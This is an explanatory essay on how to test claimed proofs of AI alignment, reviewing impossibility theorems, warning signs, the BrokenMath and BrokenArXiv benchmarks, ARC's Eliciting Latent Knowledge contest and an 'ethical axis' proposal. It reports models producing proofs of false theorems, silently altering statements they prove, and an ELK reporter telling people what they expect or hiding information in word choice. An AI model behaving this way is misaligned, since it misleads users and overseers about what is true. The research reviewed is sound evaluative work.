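*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". The system is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. The paper proves that no system can be all three.

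1. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. For simplicity, suppose that A always gives an answer.
2. Write a program G that asks A about G. If A answers "always stops", G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once.
3. If A answered "always stops", it would be wrong, so a safe A never gives that answer.
4. G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this, but A can't say so without making it false.

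The proof is correct, and a version of it also covers questions with a time limit. A safe system needs nearly T steps to establish that a certain program won't stop within T steps, while a person who trusts the system has a short proof.

However, the definition of "safe" includes a system that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, and one that answers "don't know" to every question. If we replace "safe" with "never wrong", the theorem describes a limit on systems that never answer incorrectly, which is interesting but has little to do with harm.

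The definition of AGI also sets a standard that no person could meet. Suppose G asks Maria, who never makes a false claim, instead of A. She can't correctly answer that G stops, but any colleague who trusts her can prove that it does. A second AI system that trusts A could likewise solve A's problem. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an improved system could solve the old one's problem but would then face a new one about itself. They don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they acknowledge that looser definitions of safety and trust might be compatible with AGI.

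### The cost of agreement

Nayebi, who also proved the corrigibility theorem discussed earlier, asks how much communication alignment requires. In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, consider M tasks. Each task has a function f that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of f's expected value are all within ε of each other.

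Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange in the worst case. Here ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are, and D is the number of states in the smallest task.

| Method of communication | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any method | M · N² · log(1/ε) |
| Methods that don't leave the agents' beliefs much further apart than they started | M · N² · (ν + log(1/ε)) |
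| A class of methods that first build shared starting beliefs through small updates | M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε)) |

Doubling the number of tasks doubles the first bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound grows slowly with precision, since cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the logarithm. With 100 tasks, 10 agents and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, before the unknown constant. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore depends on an enormous number of values or agents. With 8 billion people, N² is 6.4 × 10¹⁹.

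The third bound can be enormous even for two agents and one task, because D may be astronomically large. But it applies to only one class of methods. An earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), cites a theorem by Scott Aaronson that two agents who start with the same beliefs need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure. If δ and ε are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. Nayebi reasonably objects that people and AI systems won't start with the same beliefs.

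Nayebi also proves that agreement is always reachable, within a number of messages on the order of

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is now the size of the largest task. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128. This is a number of messages that always suffices, so it doesn't show that agreement must cost so much.

The weak point is how the model defines "alignment". All the agents estimate the same f, so they disagree about facts and not about what is valuable. Two people who want different things would need different functions, which the model doesn't allow. The criterion also doesn't require f to be good. Agents that agree on its expected value count as aligned even if f gives high values to states in which people suffer. The theorems show how hard it is to reach a consensus on estimates, which may be one part of alignment. Nayebi's advice to choose a short list of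 values is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which values to include.

### Who supplies the first aligned part?

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and suggests designing around it. Developers would start with a finite set of parts they have proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. They could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof of alignment.

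The approach works for halting because each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. Other properties can be lost more easily when components are combined. Suppose two purchasing programs share an account containing £150, and each spends at most £100. Neither can overdraw the account alone, but together they can. So for each property, someone has to prove that the permitted combinations preserve it.

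For alignment, the essential part is a judge, a function J that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. Whenever J rejects the network's output, Melo and colleagues replace it with a stock reply that J accepts. J therefore accepts every final output, however the network behaves. But as with V in the first section's toy example, the proof also holds for a J that accepts only harmful replies. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied J and call defining it the main difficulty in practice.

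### Impossible by definition

*Why AI Alignment Is Not Reliably Achievable Without a Functional Model* (2025) offers a "model-theoretic proof" that no system can stay reliably aligned in new situations unless it has six internal functions: evaluation, modelling, adaptation, stability, decomposition and bridging. These functions come from the author's own Functional Model of Intelligence. The paper first makes "recursive coherence preservation" a requirement for lasting alignment, then proves that only systems with all six functions can meet it.

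*The Recursive Coherence Principle* (Williams, 2025), a companion paper, shows how much the argument depends on its definitions. It describes coherence as keeping the meaning of concepts intact from one reasoning step to the next. It lists five requirements for preserving coherence and asserts that only the Functional Model, "by definition", satisfies all five. It adds that, again by definition, no architecture without the model's core functions can preserve coherence.

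A rival could use the same method to define coherence as whatever a system preserves by perceiving, remembering, choosing and apologising, and then prove that alignment requires the ability to apologise. To avoid this circularity, Williams would need a measure of coherence that doesn't mention the six functions. Researchers could then remove one function from a working system and see whether coherence falls. Even if it does, that wouldn't show that coherent systems have good values. Williams writes that coherence isn't about truth as such, and someone can reason consistently, keep every concept intact and still swindle people.

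*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims five separate proofs of impossibility. One is based on the idea that safe policies have "measure zero" among all policies, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But members of a measure-zero set can be easy to find, as whole numbers are among the real numbers. By Yao's definitions, a policy is perfectly safe if none of its outputs cause harm, so a system that answers every request with the same harmless sentence qualifies. That system is useless. But a serious impossibility result would have to show that no useful system is safe, and the size of the set of safe policies doesn't settle that.

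### What a developer has to give up

Readers have to ask what "aligned" means in an impossibility proof, just as they do with a guarantee. If it means "outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs", a proof that nobody can certify alignment is no more informative about human values than a proof that somebody can. An impossibility proof also needs the same evidence that real systems meet its assumptions, even though a pessimistic conclusion may sound more cautious than an optimistic one.

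The sound theorems do rule out some claims. Suppose a company claims its tool can take any AI model, quickly decide whether the model will ever cause harm, and never be wrong. Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness results are good reasons to reject that claim without examining the tool. A credible claim would have to give up generality, certainty or speed.

The company could accept only models built for verification, or let the tool return "don't know" for the rest. It could run an exact solver, which might take too long to be practical. Or it could test a sample and accept some doubt. If 299 independent tests produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided that users' requests resemble the tests. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

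## In what order should a reader test an unfamiliar proposal?

A reader with one evening for an unfamiliar proposal can't run every test described so far. Going by how rigorous the proposal looks can mislead them, because mathematics can distort that impression. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) paid 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's, 50 cents each to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. The abstracts came from well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and contained an equation whose symbols corresponded to nothing in the abstract.

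| Field of degree | Participants | Rating with the equation minus rating of the other abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100, so familiarity with research did not protect them. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training does protect people, but the experiment didn't test this, and people with science degrees differ from others in many ways. Sixteen medical participants are also too few to show whether doctors are unaffected.

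Eriksson's result is a reason for caution but not a general law of psychology, because there seems to be no direct replication and similar studies give mixed results. Tal and Wansink (2014) reported in *Blinded with science* that trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive, but Dragicevic and Jansen failed to reproduce this in 2018. Other researchers had found that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more convincing. When Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested this on undergraduates in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, the students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the neuroscience.

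Researchers add needless mathematics to real papers too. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call this "mathiness". They describe how vague definitions can hide problems in a theory while the theory makes weak arguments in the prose seem stronger. Their examples include the convergence theorem for Adam and a case from one of Steinhardt's own papers. They don't measure how common the practice is.

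### What shortcuts can and can't do

Experts who receive many claimed breakthroughs rely on warning signs. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. Several signs concern form, such as authors not using TeX (the typesetting system that mathematicians prefer), ignoring earlier work, or dwelling on deep philosophical implications. Others concern content, such as a method that would also prove something stronger that may be false, or one that conflicts with a known impossibility result the authors never mention. Aaronson wrote that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, and he named two exceptions, the quantum computing pioneers David Deutsch and Lov Grover.

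AI systems have made a paper's form a much less useful sign of its quality, because anyone can now get a neatly typeset paper with a full bibliography. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI-assisted manuscripts in three archives used more complex language than others, and that this language often disguised weak contributions. Readers can still judge a paper by its content. For example, a claimed proof that a machine can learn human values from behaviour alone conflicts with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

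A 2025 guide on the forum LessWrong, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, lists warning signs for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot. The chatbot confirmed the breakthrough after a long conversation, the person has never published in the field, and the text contains words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" or "coherence". The guide advises these people to show the work to a different model with its memory off, and to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They should then state a testable hypothesis, publish their predictions and run an experiment. A commenter objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis or an experiment. The guide's author largely agreed, but feared that people who had fooled themselves would use any exception as an excuse.

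Forums have also adopted rules about AI-written text. In 2025, LessWrong barred first-time writers from including any, and suggested that established users spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 100 minutes for a 5,000-word proposal. Since 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, and it automatically rejects posts that score too high on a detector. The rule exempts code, and also facts and arguments that an author found with AI help but wrote up personally. The rule exists because readers treat a post as testimony, so an author should be able to explain why they are so confident of a claim. The EA Forum (2026) labels posts by their detector score, partly because some authors had claimed to have substantially edited low-effort AI text.

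These rules help moderators judge who wrote a text, but they don't test whether the theorem is true. AI help is no longer a sign of error in mathematics, since AI systems now solve open problems, including many in OpenAI's October release. In an earlier test set by mathematicians, the best system got six or seven of ten research questions basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The LessWrong guide itself says AI involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea.

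Shortcuts also harm outsiders more than insiders. One reader of the guide recognised their own project in its list, felt crushed, and got no reply from any expert they wrote to. "Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models" warns that editors who can no longer judge work by its writing may rely instead on the author's reputation and institution.

Warning signs are useful for deciding what to read first, but they are a poor reason to call a proposal wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of the unsound ones and 30% of the sound ones. Discarding every proposal with the sign leaves 198 unsound and 7 sound ones. This raises the reader's chance of picking a sound proposal from 1% to 3.4%, but it also discards three of the ten sound proposals.

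### Ask a model for a refutation, not an opinion

Readers can also get help from AI, but models often produce supposed proofs of false claims. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned each of 504 recent mathematics competition problems into a plausible false theorem. One problem, whose solution shows that a polynomial has a non-real root, became a request to prove that it has none. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the false versions. When asked for proofs, GPT-5 produced them for 29% of the false theorems and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70%.

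On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. An alignment proposal with an unfamiliar formalism is more like the harder problems, the ones GPT-5 couldn't solve.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a harder test, BrokenArXiv, with 87 false statements based on new research papers. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. All four have successors that may do better, but scores vary so widely between models that a reader shouldn't assume they do.

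Suppose half the theorems a reader submits are false, and a model offers proofs of 90% of the true ones. If it also "proves" 28% of the false ones, as GPT-5.5 did, then 76% of the theorems it claims to prove are true. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate, only 49% are true, which is about the same as the half that were true to begin with, so the model's proof gives the reader almost no information.

Asking an AI model to rate a proposal or judge its novelty has its own problems. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewording an abstract raised AI reviewers' ratings of soundness and contribution even more than their ratings of presentation. This resembles Eriksson's effect, but with AI readers. Models can also underrate new work. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) included a set of questions from accepted papers that were still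 open. When models gave one of these questions a novelty grade of 2, only 9% of their answers plainly said it was open, compared with 73% when they gave it a 4.

*PRAIB* (2026) found that GPT-5 engaged with the mathematics in 75.8% of its reviews, compared with 42.7% for human reviewers. This doesn't show that GPT-5 can find errors in a proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, and found that the task was very challenging for the checkers. Some of their apparent false alarms may have been real errors that the authors hadn't noticed.

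A reader can reduce these problems by asking the model for something easy to check, such as "Find an agent that meets every assumption below and still harms people. Give numbers." Asking "Is this proof of alignment sound?" invites agreement. If the model answers with an agent that has two outcomes worth 1 and 0, the reader can check each assumption by hand without trusting the model.

A few precautions follow from the experiments:

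- **Use a model that didn't help write the proposal.** When Petrov and colleagues made models believe that they had produced the false theorem themselves, the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points.
- **Ask first whether the statement is true.** This cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points. But models often proved a corrected theorem without mentioning the change, so the reader has to compare the statement proved with the one submitted.
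- **Ignore stated confidence.** Choosing among 16 answers by the model's own confidence barely helped.
- **Plant an error.** The reader can reverse an inequality in a copy of the proposal and submit the copy in a separate conversation. If the model approves it, its approval of the original means little.

### A contest that answered proposals with counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, judged the entries in an early 2022 contest by trying to refute them. The contest problem came from ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Developers want to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about what the AI knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the right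 answer.

Two different reporters do equally well in that training. One translates what the AI knows, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first reports the theft and the second reports that the diamond is safe.

ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training methods that would produce the first kind of reporter. It answered proposals by describing a concrete case in which the method would still produce the second kind. For example, some entrants suggested rewarding answers that are useful to another AI, reasoning that the other AI would need the truth. ARC replied that a reporter could say what people expect to hear and hide the useful information in its choice of words.

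*ELK prize results* (2022) reports that ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No entry solved the problem. Many proposals shared an approach, so ARC could group them into a few families and answer a family with one counterexample. It also paid for ideas it could refute, because finding a new counterexample reveals something about the problem.

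ARC wanted training methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be plausible, not likely. A training method that fails this test might still work on most systems that people build. But the standard is fair for a proposal that claims a guarantee, because one case that meets the assumptions and lacks the guaranteed property refutes the theorem.

### The procedure

The best order depends on how long each test takes and how many proposals it eliminates. Suppose test A takes a minutes and eliminates a share p of proposals, while test B takes b minutes and independently eliminates a share q. Running A first takes a + (1 − p)·b minutes on average, and running B first takes b + (1 − q)·a. So A should go first if a/p is less than b/q.

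For example, renaming the symbols might take 10 minutes and eliminate half of the proposals, while checking a proof might take two hours and eliminate a tenth. Renaming first takes an average of 70 minutes per proposal, compared with 129 for checking the proof first. As AI makes correct proofs more common, checking them will eliminate fewer proposals and should come later.

The times below are rough estimates for a reader with some university mathematics.

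| Test | Time | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim as "if these assumptions hold, this system has this property" | 5 minutes | There is no guarantee to judge yet. The proposal may still contain a hypothesis worth testing |
| 2. Replace names such as "benevolence" with letters, and reverse the sign of every value | 10 minutes | The theorem may be true, but it doesn't distinguish good values from bad ones |
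| 3. Find one system that has the property and one that lacks it | 15 minutes | The property may apply to nothing or exclude nothing. Ask the author for both examples |
| 4. Compare the claim with known results | 30 minutes | The proof contains an error or relies on an unstated assumption |
| 5. Ask two or three models for a counterexample, and check it by hand | 1 hour | A valid counterexample refutes the theorem as stated. Finding none is weak evidence for it |
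| 6. Compare the formal statement with the prose, list the axioms and check the proof | Hours to days | This proof doesn't establish the claim, though another might |
| 7. List the assumptions and find out who could check each one | Days | The guarantee covers fewer systems or people than the author suggests |
| 8. Test the built system, and let someone attack it | Weeks or months | The guarantee doesn't transfer to this system |

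The first four tests together take an hour, and none requires following the proof. Few failures justify discarding a proposal. For instance, a symmetry theorem that fails the second test may still be useful for removing a judge's bias towards the first answer it reads, though its author can't present it as a guarantee of good values. A reader should also adapt the order to the claim. If someone claims only that a program can't open files outside one directory, reversing the sign of its values is irrelevant, and the reader should start with the formal statement and assumptions.

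### An intrinsic ethical axis in language models

A 2026 forum post proposes that language models contain an "intrinsic ethical axis". It builds on Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations, and suggests that this direction is an expression of a deeper axis, running from "integration" to "dissolution", that reflects the structure of ethics. By its account, developers would not have to impose values from outside, because a model that could perceive its own position on the axis would orient itself towards the good.

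The post contains no theorem, so it offers no guarantee. Its main argument is roughly that a model with an ethical axis will behave well if it can perceive its position on that axis. This doesn't follow even if the axis exists, since a swindler can know that a statement is a lie and still tell it.

A reader can rename the ends of the axis P and Q to check whether the mathematics determines which end is good. To find the axis, someone has to collect and label examples of helpful and harmful behaviour. If that person swaps the labels, the same procedure returns the same line pointing the other way. The people who label the examples therefore define the good, contrary to the post's statement that "No one defines it".

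A reader can test the post's terms with examples. The post treats cooperation as integration and predation as dissolution. But a price-fixing cartel is close, stable cooperation, and a court that breaks it up is dissolving it. So integration and dissolution don't match good and bad, unless someone defines "integration" to mean only the good kind.

A reader can check a proposal against known results. The Assistant Axis hardly separates an angel from a demon, which would be odd if it mainly measured ethics. Lu and colleagues also observed that the model's position on the axis moves in long conversations, even if the axis itself stays fixed under conversational pressure, as the post also argues.

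The axis is a proxy for human moral judgement, and not a very accurate one. The post also claims that the axis escapes Goodhart's law because it "isn't a proxy", but the post's own standard for success is a correlation above 0.5 with that judgement, which could leave up to 75% of the variation unexplained. If scores and judgements follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and a system picks the highest-scoring of ten replies, about one in five of its picks will be worse than its average reply by human judgement.

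A reader could ask a model for actions that sound bad but are good, such as amputating a gangrenous leg, and for actions that sound good but are bad, such as charming a lonely widow into changing her will. An axis that only tracks pleasant language would get both wrong. The post has no proof to check, but it includes a sketch of a program. The post says its method is not filtering, which it describes as blocking bad outputs after the model has generated them, but the program writes ten replies and then removes those that score below a threshold.

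The post handles its experiment better than most proposals of its kind do. It labels its central hypothesis speculative, sets numerical thresholds in advance and explains what each negative result would mean. The forum's automatic filter, which can't assess these strengths, rejected the post. Each of the four proposed phases could be improved with little extra work.

1. *Do separately trained models have the same axis?* The post requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their axes. But each model has its own coordinates, and the three models that Lu and colleagues studied don't even have the same number of them, so this similarity is undefined. Researchers could instead check whether the models rank the same 1,000 actions alike. They should also do this for an axis that has nothing to do with ethics, such as formal against casual language. If that one matches equally well, the agreement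 probably comes from similar training text.
2. *Does the axis match human judgement?* The test set should include many actions like the amputation, and the axis should beat a simple measure of pleasant wording.
3. *Does it predict real outcomes?* The post would count "dissolutive" outcomes. Someone has to decide which outcomes qualify, and should do so without seeing the scores.
4. *Does a model that uses the axis behave better?* Researchers should also shift the activations along a random direction by the same amount. Otherwise they can't tell whether an improvement comes from this axis or from disturbing the model.

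A reader can find within five minutes that the proposal's guarantee fails. Its hypothesis about a direction in activation space is still specific enough to test, and someone with access to an open-weight model could try the second phase in perhaps a week. A good result would give developers another signal to monitor, but it would not show that the direction reflects ethics itself, since models learn from text full of human moral opinions.

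### What a proposer can supply

Most of the hour that the first four tests take goes into reconstructing things the author already knows. An author can put them on one page:

- the claim in a single sentence, with its assumptions
- a list of the symbols, with the observation or measurement that fixes each one
- a small numerical example of a system that has the property and of one that lacks it
- the closest impossibility result, and the assumption that avoids it
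- for a formal proof, the statement and its definitions in one short file, along with the list of axioms
- an experiment with a control, a threshold chosen in advance and the result that would make the author give up the claim

The author should also disclose which parts an AI system wrote and which parts a person has checked. It also helps to publish the attempts at refutation, including the exact prompts, the models' answers and the changes made in response to each valid counterexample. Readers can then look for new counterexamples instead of finding the old ones again.
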